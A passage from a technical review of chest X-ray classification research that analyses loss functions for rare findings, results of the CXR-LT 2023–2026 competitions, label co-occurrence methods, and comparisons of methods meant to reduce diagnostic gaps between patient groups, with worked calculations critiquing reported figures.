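Seven of the nine models had lower sensitivity for Black patients, and seven for patients under 30. Disease tended to be milder in younger patients and more severe in white patients. Groups with milder disease would have more positive cases just above the cut-off, where a small scoring error causes a miss, so the models may have scored these groups as accurately as the others and still missed more cases.

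Drukker and colleagues judged sensitivity and false alarms by the middle estimate alone, ignoring the margin of error. If they had required the whole 95% interval to stay within the limits, they could generally have called a model unbiased in only two comparisons, Hispanic with non-Hispanic patients and white non-Hispanic patients with everyone else. For age, sex and the individual racial groups, 814 patients were too few to rule out a gap of ten points.

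## Competitions and benchmarks on rare and co-occurring findings

A rare finding poses much the same statistical problem as a small patient group, because a handful of images determine both what a network learns and how well it appears to perform. Engineers have mostly responded by changing the loss function or the choice of training images. Since 2023, the CXR-LT competitions (for long-tailed chest X-ray classification) have compared systems built this way.

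### Losses that favour rare findings

Suppose a finding appears in 20 of 10,000 images, and early in training a network gives it a probability of 0.10 in those 20 images and 0.05 in the rest. With binary cross-entropy, each of the 20 images pushes the finding's logit up by 0.90, and each of the others pushes it down by only 0.05. But the downward pushes total 499 and the upward pushes only 18, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to lower the finding's probability in all images.

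The simplest remedy is to multiply the loss by a weight when the finding is present. Focal loss instead shrinks the loss for answers that are already nearly right:

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p\ \text{ if present},\qquad -p^{\gamma}\ln(1-p)\ \text{ if absent}$$

Asymmetric loss uses one exponent, $\gamma_+$, when a finding is present and another, $\gamma_-$, when it is absent. When the finding is absent, it also replaces the predicted probability $p$ with $\max(p-m,0)$, so probabilities below $m$ add nothing to the loss. The label-distribution-aware margin loss (LDAM) subtracts a margin from the logit of a finding that is present, so the network must produce a higher logit to reach the same loss. The margin is proportional to $1/n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of positive images, so a finding with 200 images gets a margin 3.2 times as large as one with 20,000.

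The table shows the effect of each loss in the example. The first four rows give the push from a single image, and the last two give the total push from all 10,000 images.

| | Cross-entropy | Positive weight of 10 | Focal, γ = 2 | Asymmetric, γ₊ = 0, γ₋ = 4, m = 0.05 | Margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present, probability 0.10 | 0.90 up | 9.0 up | 1.10 up | 0.90 up | 0.96 up |
| Present, probability 0.90 | 0.10 up | 1.0 up | 0.003 up | 0.10 up | 0.23 up |
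| Absent, probability 0.05 | 0.05 down | 0.05 down | 0.0004 down | 0 | 0.05 down |
| Absent, probability 0.60 | 0.60 down | 0.60 down | 0.48 down | 0.18 down | 0.60 down |
| Total upward | 18 | 180 | 22 | 18 | 19 |
| Total downward | 499 | 499 | 4 | 0 | 499 |

Focal and asymmetric loss work mainly by reducing how much easy negatives contribute to the loss. Adding a margin has little effect on cases the network gets badly wrong, but it continues to train the network on cases it already classifies correctly.

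Most of these losses also inflate the predicted probabilities. If the images contained no information about the finding, a network trained with cross-entropy would learn to predict its prevalence, 0.002, for every image. It would predict about 0.02 with a positive weight of 10, 0.09 with the focal loss above, and 0.24 with the asymmetric loss. The ranking of the images may improve, but the outputs need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities.

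*Long-Tailed Classification of Thorax Diseases on Chest X-Ray* (2022), an early benchmark, assigned each image to one category. In one comparison, focal loss alone had an accuracy of only 0.153, averaged over common, medium and rare categories. Adding class weights raised this to 0.274, and LDAM with class weights switched on late in training reached 0.361.

The multi-label evidence is less consistent. In *Loss Design and Architecture Selection for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, Sulake (2026) adapted LDAM by treating each of 30 findings as a separate yes-or-no problem, and introduced the class weights after 60% of training. On the same ResNet-50 network, mAP was 0.325 with cross-entropy, 0.424 with LDAM and 0.067 with asymmetric loss. Compared with cross-entropy, LDAM hardly changed AUROC (0.841 to 0.844) and lowered the F1 score from 0.322 to 0.268.

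Sulake attributes the poor result for asymmetric loss to its default settings, saying they suppress the gradients from the few positive images. But with $\gamma_+=0$ those gradients are the same as with cross-entropy, as the table shows. An AUROC of 0.56 is hardly better than guessing and looks more like the result of a failed training run, especially since three of the other five leading teams in the 2026 competition used asymmetric loss and reached 0.78 to 0.88. Sulake also recommends LDAM as the default loss, citing an advantage on every architecture tested, but compared it with other losses only on ResNet-50.

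*TRCGL-Net* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. On PadChest images, a ConvNeXt network's mAP was 0.332 without LDAM and 0.296 with it, and for the six findings with fewer than 500 training images it fell from 0.128 to 0.033. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, so each result may be right for its own set-up, but together they give little reason to prefer LDAM in general.

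### Why several findings per image complicate the correction

When each image belongs to one category, giving a rare category more weight means giving its images more weight. In multi-label training, each image also counts as a negative example for most of the findings, so the effect of a weight depends on which part of the loss it multiplies.

The winning entry of CXR-LT 2026, described in *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026), weights the whole loss for each finding by

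$$w_c\propto\left(\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{\,n_c}}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad \beta=0.9999$$

The formula assumes that each additional image of a finding adds less than the one before. With $\alpha=1$, a finding with 200 positive images gets 44 times the weight of one with 20,000, whereas weighting by inverse frequency would give it 100 times the weight. But the weight applies equally to images with and without the finding. In the example above, it would leave the pushes at 499 to 18 and only give the rare finding more influence on the shared encoder. The winning team therefore also added a margin for positive labels and showed the network more images of rare findings.

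Its sampling rule repeats each image according to the rarest finding in it. For a finding with frequency $f_c$ and a chosen threshold $T$, the repeat factor is

$$r(c)=\max\left(1,\sqrt{T/f_c}\right)$$

With a threshold of 1%, the program would use an image of a finding that appears in 0.04% of the dataset five times. If the patient also has an effusion, the network trains on that effusion five times too. As the earlier calculation showed, this repetition doesn't change the odds ratio between the two findings.

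Wu and colleagues designed the original distribution-balanced loss to deal with this side effect. For each finding present in an image, they multiply the loss by approximately

$$\frac{1/n_c}{\sum_{j\ \text{present}}1/n_j}$$

If an image shows a rare finding with 20 positive images and a common one with 200, the rare finding gets a weight of 0.91 and the common one 0.09, so the common finding gains little from the extra repetitions. The winning team also calls its loss distribution-balanced, but its formula leaves out this weighting. It corrects for how rare each finding is but not for which other findings appear in the same image.

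### Using co-occurrence to improve predictions

Other methods treat the link between findings as information. A label graph has one node per finding, and the network passes information along the edges before it gives its final answer. Gogineni, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *C2A*, start from the conditional frequencies in the training labels:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{\text{images with both } i \text{ and } j}{\text{images with } j}$$

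In CheXpert, 64% of the images labelled with consolidation also have a label for atelectasis, while 41% of those with atelectasis have one for consolidation. The network first computes a separate summary $z_i$ of the image for each finding, concentrating on the regions that matter for it. It then mixes in the summaries for the other findings:

$$z_i'=z_i+\sum_j A_{ij}\,W z_j$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix, and $A$ starts as $M$ with each row scaled to sum to 1 and can change during training. For atelectasis, the initial weights are 0.38 for its own summary, 0.25 for consolidation, 0.14 for effusion and 0.11 each for the other two findings.

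Gogineni and colleagues count uncertain labels as positive, which can distort the starting frequencies. If a radiologist writes that a shadow could be atelectasis or consolidation, the image may count as evidence that the two findings occur together, even though the radiologist offered them as alternatives.

Srivastava, Gupta and Nath (2025), in *Learning Sparse Label Couplings for Multilabel Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, start with no links and let the network learn them. They adjust the logits by

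$$z'=z+0.3\,pA$$

where $p$ is the row of first-round probabilities. A penalty on the absolute size of the entries in $A$ keeps most of them near zero. If the entry from consolidation to pneumonia were 1 and the network gave consolidation a probability of 0.9, the pneumonia logit would rise by 0.27, which multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 1.3.

The winning CXR-LT entry uses a much simpler link, multiplying the probability of every abnormal finding by the square root of one minus the probability of "normal". For an image with a 75% predicted probability of being normal, this halves all the other probabilities. This link is safer than most because it follows from the meaning of "normal" and should hold at any hospital that uses the label consistently.

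*Bridging Expertise and Data* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes two matrices from clinicians' annotations, one of how often diseases occur together and one of how much knowing one disease tells us about another. A third matrix, taken from authoritative medical sources, records the direction of known links between diseases. A small graph network combines the three into an expert matrix $W^h$. The classifier's matrix $W$ starts from $W^h$, and a term in the loss, $\tau\lVert W-W^h\rVert_F^2$, penalises any departure from it.

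Zhang and colleagues call this matrix causal, but the two matrices from the annotations contain only undirected associations. An expert who has learned to look for fluid whenever the heart is enlarged will carry that habit into the annotations. Only the medical sources can show whether one disease causes another or both share a cause, so the quality of the method depends heavily on them. The approach still makes sense where data are scarce, because a network can't estimate links between findings that rarely appear together in its training data.

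### Trying to remove its influence

Causal adjustment has the opposite aim. Nie and colleagues divide the features of an X-ray into causal ones, $X$, which show the disease, and confounding ones, $C$, such as printed letters, devices or signs of another disease. They then average the prediction over the confounders as they occur in the whole dataset:

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_c P(Y\mid X,c)\,P(c)$$

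In the earlier example, B appeared in 10% of images, and the probability of A given an ambiguous shadow was 0.67 when B was present and 0.11 when it was absent. The adjusted probability is 0.1 × 0.67 + 0.9 × 0.11, or about 0.17, whether or not B is present. That is close to the correct 0.18 at a hospital where A and B are independent, but much too low for patients with B at the training hospital.

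A real network has no list of confounders to average over, so Nie and colleagues use an attention mechanism to select the causal features and treat the rest as confounding. During training, they add confounding features from randomly chosen other images to each image's causal features and require the prediction to stay the same. Nobody checks that the selected features are actually causal, so if the attention mechanism selects a chest drain, the method will keep treating the drain as a causal feature of pneumothorax.

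The table compares the five methods with and without the step that handles co-occurrence. For the expert matrix, it gives results for the first of two networks.

| Method | Test data | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2A label graph (Gogineni and colleagues) | CheXpert validation set | AUROC | 0.889 | 0.895 |
| Sparse couplings (Srivastava and colleagues) | Test set of another X-ray competition | AUROC | 0.9264 | 0.9260 |
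| TRCGL-Net label graph (Shao and colleagues) | PadChest, held-out patients | mAP | 0.438 | 0.441 |
| Expert matrix (Zhang and colleagues) | Retinal angiograms | mAP | 0.876 | 0.874 |
| | Chest X-rays, 9 labels | mAP | 0.435 | 0.461 |
| | Chest X-rays, 4 labels | mAP | 0.518 | 0.629 |
| Causal adjustment (Nie and colleagues) | ChestX-ray14, official split | AUROC | 0.824 | 0.857 |

None of these papers tests its method on data in which findings occur together at different rates than in training. Nobody knows, therefore, how much the label graphs worsen diagnosis for a patient who has one finding without the one that usually accompanies it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the links between findings may vary between institutions.

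The gap is more serious for causal adjustment. Jones and Glocker proved that removing an association that also holds in the test data can't help an ideal classifier, so a method that succeeds in removing one should score no better on the official split, and probably worse. The improvement from 0.824 to 0.857 must therefore come from something else. Mixing in features from other images is a form of data augmentation, which often helps by itself. The method improved accuracy on ChestX-ray14, but this isn't evidence that the network stopped relying on confounders.

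Several of the gains are also very small. The CheXpert validation set contains 200 studies. If a finding appears in 40 of them, moving one of those from the bottom of the ranking to the top raises the average AUROC over five findings by 0.005. The whole effect of the C2A graph was only slightly larger. Srivastava and colleagues state that their couplings consistently improved validation results but give no figures, and the only baseline they publish is slightly higher than their final score. Shao and colleagues tried three strengths for their label graph. The middle one gave the 0.441 in the table, while the weaker and stronger settings gave 0.428 and 0.421, both below the network without a graph.

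The expert matrix gave by far the largest gains, up to 11 points on the smaller list of chest findings, but no gain on the retinal images. It is more worth testing at a second hospital than the others are.

### The competitions of 2023 and 2024

The first two CXR-LT competitions used MIMIC-CXR with labels that software had extracted from the radiology reports. In 2023, 59 teams competed on 26 findings, and the top four scored a mean average precision (mAP) between 0.349 and 0.372. Hong, Dai and colleagues finished in the top five with 0.349 by combining data augmentation, reweighting, extra data and several networks (*Bag of Tricks for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Classification on Chest X-Rays*, 2023).

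*CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) reports on the second competition, which had 377,110 images and 40 findings for training, plus five findings that the organisers withheld. The best mAP fell to 0.281 because the new findings were rare. On the 26 findings from 2023, the top four scored 0.370 to 0.373, so the best result had hardly changed in a year.

The 2024 winner averaged 0.567 on findings present in more than 10% of training images, 0.263 on those between 1% and 10%, and 0.136 on rarer ones. That team used a generative model to make 100 artificial X-rays for each rare finding. Two other teams reweighted the loss and scored 0.133 and 0.136 on the rare findings, and Lin and colleagues conclude that both approaches can help. But the fourth team also reweighted its loss and scored 0.125, and every team in this comparison used at least one of the two approaches, so there is no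 baseline for measuring improvement.

Label quality affected the scores too. People read the reports to label a smaller test set of 406 studies. The best mAP on that set was 0.526 across 26 findings, compared with about 0.37 for the same findings with automatic labels, although a different mix of cases may explain some of the difference. The software's pneumonia labels had a precision of only 0.19 when compared with the human labels. On the five withheld findings, the best mAP was 0.129.

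### CXR-LT 2026

For the third competition, Dong and colleagues switched to PadChest. Teams trained on 142,928 images with report-derived labels for 30 findings. The development and test sets had 1,620 and 1,400 images from PadChest-GR, whose labels radiologists had checked. Of the 72 teams that registered, 21 submitted final predictions, and the organisers describe the six best for the main task.

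The winning mAP was 0.585, against 0.483 for the runner-up. This is no sign of progress since 2024, because the hospital, the findings, the labels and their prevalence all changed. The organisers also grouped the findings by how common they are:

| Rank | All 30 findings | Normal | Common (over 10%) | Medium (1–10%) | Rare (0.1–1%) | Very rare (under 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.873 | 0.734 | 0.484 | 0.468 | 0.826 |
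| 2 | 0.483 | 0.870 | 0.736 | 0.489 | 0.455 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.460 | 0.835 | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.430 | 0.852 | 0.690 | 0.429 | 0.359 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.395 | 0.796 | 0.661 | 0.384 | 0.368 | 0.258 |
| 6 | 0.236 | 0.780 | 0.568 | 0.281 | 0.157 | 0.038 |

Performance falls from common to medium findings, but the winner's score is higher for very rare findings than for common ones. This contradicts Dong and colleagues' statement that performance consistently decreases as findings become rarer. Some of the decline comes from the measure, because average precision is lower for rarer findings even when a network recognises them equally well.

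The winner's lead comes almost entirely from the last column, where the scores match the averages for six findings, including pneumothorax, emphysema and hydropneumothorax (air and fluid together around the lung). On the other 24 findings, the winner averages 0.525 and the runner-up 0.521.

Those six scores seem to be based on very few images. If a finding has one positive image, its average precision is 1 divided by that image's place in the ranking. The six teams scored 1.000, 0.013, 0.003, 0.167, 0.009 and 0.008 on hydropneumothorax. These scores would fit a single positive image that the winner ranked first, the fourth team sixth and the runner-up about 77th. The winner also scored 1.000 on emphysema, where no other team exceeded 0.503. The winner's results may not be due to luck alone, since it also led on the separate development set, with 0.583 against 0.535. But the size of its lead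 on the test set may depend on fewer than a dozen X-rays.

The organisers also tested every system on altered copies of the images. They enlarged or shrank each image by 10%, shifted it by 10% in each direction, and added random noise to about half of them. The winner's mAP fell from 0.585 to 0.529, and the share of positive cases it detected at a fixed threshold, averaged over the findings, fell from 30% to 19%. Every other team's score also fell, and the fifth team's fell the most, from 0.395 to 0.302. The shifts are no larger than ordinary differences in how a patient stands. The noise is heavier, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Because the organisers applied all the changes together, the test can't show which of them lowered the scores.

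The published calibration errors are hard to believe. The winner's is 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the winner detects only 30% of positive cases at a threshold of 0.5, so it must give most findings a probability below 0.5. Most findings are absent from most images, so the true error can't be nearly that large. The figure would make sense if the software had compared the probability of a finding with the share of correct yes-or-no answers. A correct probability of 0.02 for an absent finding would then count as an error of almost 1, and systems that gave absent findings higher probabilities would get better calibration scores. The same problem may affect Sulake's figures, in which ordinary cross-entropy has an error of 0.89 and LDAM 0.56.

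*Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists four more teams, ranked seventh to tenth, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.50, about the level of chance. Three of the four had been among the best on the development set, with an mAP of about 0.53 and an AUROC of about 0.90. Both sets were random samples from the same hospital, so a network that did well on one should not fall to chance on the other. A mistake in the submitted files, such as predictions in the wrong order, is a much more likely explanation than the one Dong, Lin and colleagues give, that the task is difficult.

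### Findings that no one trained on

The second task covered six findings whose labels the teams could not use for training: scoliosis, osteopenia (low bone density), bulla (a large air pocket in the lung), infarction, adenopathy (swollen lymph nodes) and goitre. Teams used vision-language models. The winning team, which had also won the first task, averaged the similarity between each X-ray and several written descriptions of each finding. It scored an mAP of 0.43, and the next two teams scored 0.31 and 0.22.

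Guessing would score about 0.17 on this task, compared with about 0.06 on the first, so the drop from 0.585 to 0.43 understates how much worse performance was on this task. The winner did well on scoliosis (0.88), bulla (0.64) and goitre (0.62), but poorly on osteopenia (0.13) and infarction (0.02). Every test image showed at least one of the six findings, and nearly all showed exactly one. The task therefore measured how well a system tells these findings apart. It did not test systems on X-rays with none of the six, which would make up most of the X-rays in a hospital and produce most of the false alarms.

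The test set combined 305 images from PadChest-GR with 79 from the NIH. All three teams had a higher mAP on the NIH images, even though these came from a hospital that supplied none of the competition's training data.

| Team | mAP, PadChest-GR | mAP, NIH | AUROC, PadChest-GR | AUROC, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.514 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 0.272 | 0.385 | 0.647 | 0.629 |
| 3 | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.560 | 0.525 |

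One reason is the mix of findings. Scoliosis appears in 80% of the PadChest-GR images, each other finding in at most 8%, and infarction in none. In the NIH set, scoliosis falls to 35%, while bulla rises from 5% to 27% and adenopathy from 3% to 19%. Average precision rises more when a rare finding becomes fairly common than it falls when a very common one becomes less common. By a rough calculation, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.80 for every finding would have an mAP of about 0.37 on the PadChest-GR set and 0.42 on the NIH set. AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence, rose only for the winner.

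Dong and colleagues give further reasons not to take the result as evidence of good generalisation. They found the NIH candidates by searching reports and kept only those radiologists confirmed, so the set probably contains unusually clear examples. The NIH hospital's research patients may also differ from patients elsewhere. The labels came from a direct reading of the images, not from an existing list of findings, and the images also differed in resolution, brightness and view. A third of the NIH average depends on four X-rays, because the set has one case of osteopenia and three of infarction.

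### What a leaderboard cannot separate

The six leading systems in the main task differed in almost everything. They used images between 224 and 768 pixels wide and at least four types of network. One started from a model trained on more than 700,000 chest X-rays, others from models trained on everyday photographs. The winner combined a network already trained on MIMIC-CXR, the weighted loss, the sampling rule, an average of two trained models, an average over several versions of each image, and the correction for normal images. Its paper doesn't report results with any of these left out.

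Dong and colleagues say that the ranking compares complete systems, but in their shorter overview they credit the winner's success in both tasks to vision-language training. This seems wrong for the main task, because the winning network there was an image classifier that received no text.

The ranking of the teams also depends on the data and the measure. The third-placed team had the best F1 score, 0.450 against the winner's 0.352, because its probabilities suited the fixed threshold. It also had the best mAP, 0.652 against 0.591, on 300 images the organisers drew from the training data. The systems had probably been trained on those images, so these mAP scores mainly show how well each system had fitted the report-derived labels.

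To find out which method helps, researchers have to change one part at a time. Sulake's experiments suggest that the choice of network matters about as much as the loss. With LDAM as the loss in both cases, replacing ResNet-50 with the much larger ConvNeXt-Large raised mAP from 0.424 to 0.522, about the same gain as replacing cross-entropy with LDAM. These scores come from development data, though, and the mAP of Sulake's final entry fell to 0.395 on the test set.

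Shao and colleagues added their components one at a time. Artificial X-rays of rare findings raised mAP from 0.367 to 0.436, while adding the attention module and then the label graph raised it only to 0.438 and 0.441. This first gain is the best evidence here for any single remedy, but it may be flawed because the network started from weights that the CXR-LT winner had published for the same task. If the winner had trained those weights on PadChest, the network had already been trained on some of the patients in the validation set. Each figure also seems to come from a single training run, so it would be sensible to repeat the runs on PadChest-GR.

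## Comparative trials of methods meant to reduce gaps between patient groups

Engineers can give images from a small patient group more weight in training, much as they do for rare findings. Other methods are designed to reduce the performance gap between groups directly, and most of these aim for equalized odds, meaning the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate in every group. The largest comparisons disagree about how well such methods work on data similar to the training data, but a gap removed at one hospital can clearly reappear at another.

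### Six ways to narrow a gap

Balancing, the simplest method, repeats images from smaller groups until every group is equally common in training. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) count 78.2% white, 14.7% Asian and 7.1% Black patients in their CheXpert data. Balancing would show the network each image of a Black patient 11 times as often as one of a white patient. As with rare findings, repetition does not remove associations between groups and findings, so an enlarged heart would still be more common in the Black patients (18.3% against 11.5%).

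GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, concentrates training on the worst-off group. After each batch of images it multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ a small constant, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With $\eta=0.01$ and two groups whose losses stay at 0.6 and 0.4, the first group's weight relative to the second's grows about sevenfold in 1,000 batches. This helps if the first group has had too little influence on training, but if its loss is high because its labels are wrong, more of the training goes towards fitting the errors. Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels. It trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong.

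A third approach adds a penalty for unequal treatment to the loss. A simple version is

$$L=L_{\text{BCE}}+\lambda\sum_{g}\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\left|\bar p_{g,y}-\bar p_{y}\right|$$

Here $\bar p_{g,1}$ is the average probability the network gives to ill patients in group $g$, $\bar p_1$ is the average for all ill patients, and $y=0$ means healthy. The penalty falls when the worst group's average rises, but also when the best group's average drops.

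Adversarial training is meant to remove group information from the encoder's output. A small second network is trained to predict the patient's group from that output, and the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) instead edits the X-rays, using a generator that moves each image halfway towards the other sex or age group.

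A hospital can also keep the network unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group. For example, it might lower the pneumothorax threshold for women until the software detects the same share of cases in women as in men. If the network ranks men's scans more accurately than women's, equalising false alarm rates as well would mean replacing some of the men's results with random ones. *OxEnsemble* (2025) points out that this method requires a record of each patient's group, which the image doesn't include.

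A generator can produce artificial X-rays of the kinds of patients who are rare in the archive. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) does this for MIMIC-CXR and measures the result by the F1 score of the worst-performing group across 14 labels. Artificial images add examples, but a generator that has learned an unwanted association from the archive will reproduce it.

### The head-to-head comparisons

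In 2022 Zhang and colleagues compared seven fairness methods with three simple baselines: a network trained only to minimise average loss over all patients, a balanced network, and a separate network for each group. They trained separate classifiers for "no finding", pneumothorax and fracture on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and tuned each method to maximise AUROC in the group where it performed worst. They also checked the "no finding" labels of MIMIC-CXR.

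No method significantly outperformed balancing, which sometimes outperformed the plain network, mostly on AUROC. Just Train Twice (JTT) and a similar method seemed to produce less accurate and less well-calibrated networks. Penalties equalised sensitivity and false-alarm rates between ethnic groups only when the penalty weight $\lambda$ was large enough to reduce AUROC sharply. At every penalty strength, any gain in a group's sensitivity came with a loss of specificity.

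In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) extended the comparison to ten methods and ten datasets, including skin photographs, retinal images, CT and brain MRI. They trained over 7,000 models, each for a single yes-or-no task. Again, no method significantly beat the plain network on overall AUROC, the worst group's AUROC or the gap between groups. They also trained networks on one dataset and tested them on another, pairing CheXpert with MIMIC-CXR and one set of brain scans with a second. Some methods that had ranked above the plain network on data from the training source ranked below it on the other dataset.

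The methods may still be useful despite these results. The statistical test compares average ranks across the benchmark's 20 combinations of dataset and patient attribute. By a rough calculation, a method would have to place about 3.4 ranks above the plain network, out of 11, to count as significantly better. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps and ignores patient groups, came first for both overall and worst-group AUROC but didn't reach that margin.

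The easiest improvement came from changing how plain networks were selected. Engineers usually train several versions and keep the one with the best overall score. Zong and colleagues instead kept the one with the highest AUROC for its worst-off group, considering only versions where no alternative did better for one group without doing worse for another. This significantly improved results for the worst-off group without significantly reducing overall AUROC.

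Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, reported more encouraging results for networks tested on data from the same source as their training data. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four findings, four patient attributes, six training methods and various settings. Networks trained without a bias correction missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and adversarial training could close that gap at a similar AUROC.

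Yang and colleagues probably disagree with Zhang and colleagues partly because the two teams chose their networks differently. Zhang and colleagues selected on worst-group AUROC, which excludes strongly penalised networks, while Yang and colleagues looked for the smallest gap available at each level of accuracy. A network can also close a gap in underdiagnosis by raising all its scores for one age group, much as a separate threshold for that group would. This preserves the ranking within the group but worsens calibration. Yang and colleagues found that networks with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age.

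They then tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Accuracy on the Boston data predicted accuracy on these collections, but fairness often didn't transfer. Of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, five showed a negative correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere, and three more showed only a weak positive one. For effusion and age, the correlation was 0.98. For pneumothorax, comparing white men with Black women, it was −0.50, so the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have the largest gaps elsewhere.

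In one example, a plain "no finding" network trained on CheXpert had almost the same underdiagnosis rate for women and men on CheXpert data. When it was tested on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Engineers could not have foreseen this gap from the CheXpert data, because it arose from the change of hospital affecting the two groups differently.

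Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the network whose encoder output is least useful for predicting the patient's group. In 42 tests on outside data, this left smaller gaps on average than choosing the network with the smallest gap on data from the training source, and adversarial training did best among the methods. These results fit the theory that hiding group information helps only where the association between group and disease has changed. The reported p-value of 10⁻¹¹⁷ overstates the certainty, probably because the analysis treats resamplings as separate observations, as in the CheXzero study. Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so the advice on racial gaps is based on data from just two American hospitals.

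None of the three comparisons tested separate thresholds for each group, which Zhang and colleagues left for future work. This omission is serious because adjusting thresholds takes the least work of any remedy and is the easiest to reverse. *FairMedFM* (2024) later extended this kind of benchmark to 20 foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for many tasks, but it tested only three correction methods for classification.

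### When a smaller gap means worse care

The 2026 study of edited X-rays compared several methods on 15 findings in ChestX-ray14. Its results for patients under and over 60, given as medians over the findings, show that the gap between groups can be misleading by itself.

| Method | AUROC in the worse-off age group | Gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.731 | 0.052 |
| Balancing | 0.737 | 0.049 |
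| X-rays edited by the new generator | 0.698 | 0.053 |
| Mixup (blending images from different groups) | 0.609 | 0.026 |
| X-rays edited by an older type of generator | 0.490 | 0.019 |

The network with the smallest gap between patient groups does no better than guessing. Mixup halved the gap, but performance fell by about 0.12 for the worse-off group and by more for the better-off group. Philosophers call this levelling down. *OxEnsemble* notes that a classifier that gives every patient the same answer has equal error rates across groups.

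The table is weak evidence against Mixup because Mixup was trained in smaller batches and for fewer rounds than the plain network. The older generator's result seems to come from a technical fault, since its edited images still revealed the patient's sex almost perfectly but had become useless for diagnosis.

A method can also narrow a gap partly by levelling down, so that one group gains while the other loses. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*, trained a network to tell two types of heart failure apart. It worked better for Black patients (AUROC 0.777) than for white patients (0.647). When the team averaged its output with a prediction from age, sex, race and other illnesses, the gap shrank from 0.130 to 0.024. White patients gained 0.089, but Black patients lost 0.065. The test set had only 50 Black patients, so that loss could be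 due to chance. Leaving race out of the inputs gave 0.740 for Black patients and 0.682 for white patients, which was better for Black patients and worse for white patients than including it. The difference between the best and worst age groups also grew, from 0.163 to 0.193.

Zong and colleagues argue against levelling down in diagnosis, because it harms some patients without helping others. They prefer to judge a network by how well it performs for its worst-off group. Zhang and colleagues add the practical reason that engineers can always take a network that is best for the worst-off group and make its performance equal across groups by degrading its answers for everyone else, but they can't easily do the reverse.

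The case for accepting some levelling down is stronger when patients compete for something scarce. Zong and colleagues give the example of intensive-care beds, and a triage queue for chest X-rays is similar. If software detects disease more reliably in men, sick men move ahead of sick women whose disease it missed. Making the software less sensitive for men would move those women up, but only by making someone else wait longer, so raising its sensitivity for women is better whenever possible. When a diagnosis takes nothing from other patients, the argument against levelling down seems decisive.

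### Why equal error rates conflict with calibration

If 10% of the patients in one group are ill and 30% in another, with 1,000 patients in each, a classifier can have either equal error rates in the two groups or results that imply the same probability of illness in both.

| | Equal error rates: 10% ill | Equal error rates: 30% ill | Calibrated: 10% ill | Calibrated: 30% ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
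| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 54% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 2.6% | 16% |
| Ill among flagged patients | 47% | 77% | 70% | 70% |
| Ill among other patients | 2.4% | 8.7% | 5% | 5% |

When error rates are equal across the two groups, a flagged patient has a 47% chance of disease in one group and a 77% chance in the other. The calibrated version of the classifier assigns a probability of 0.70 to flagged patients and 0.05 to everyone else, and both probabilities are accurate in both groups. However, it misses 46% of the ill patients in the group where disease is less common and 10% in the other.

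No cleverer classifier can escape this. If $\mu_1$ is the average probability given to ill patients and $\mu_0$ the average for healthy ones, calibration requires the overall average to equal the prevalence $\pi$:

$$\pi\mu_1+(1-\pi)\mu_0=\pi$$

If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the same in both groups, this equation has to hold for two different values of $\pi$. That is possible only if $\mu_1=1$ and $\mu_0=0$, so the classifier would have to be perfect.

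When treatment guidelines depend on risk, doctors need calibrated probabilities, for example to order a CT scan above a 10% chance of disease. Zhang and colleagues warn that a network altered to satisfy equalized odds will in effect apply a different cut-off to each group, without anyone having chosen those cut-offs on medical grounds. They conclude that some gaps shouldn't be corrected, such as those that arise because a disease is harder to see in old patients with several conditions.

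### Newer methods

Mottez and colleagues kept the encoder of a chest X-ray network unchanged and replaced the final layer with XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, for four findings. They report higher accuracy and smaller gaps by sex, age and race on CheXpert. Combining XGBoost with active learning, which prioritises uncertain or under-represented images, reduced the gaps most on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Refitting an ordinary linear layer in the same way also narrowed the gaps by sex and age, so part of the benefit came from refitting alone.

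Their fairness measure is a problem because it compares AUPRC, which depends on prevalence, between groups with different prevalence. By a rough calculation, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.85 in both groups would have an AUPRC of about 0.61 for enlarged hearts in Black patients and 0.50 in white patients. Differences in prevalence probably explain some of the original network's average racial gap of 8.7 points.

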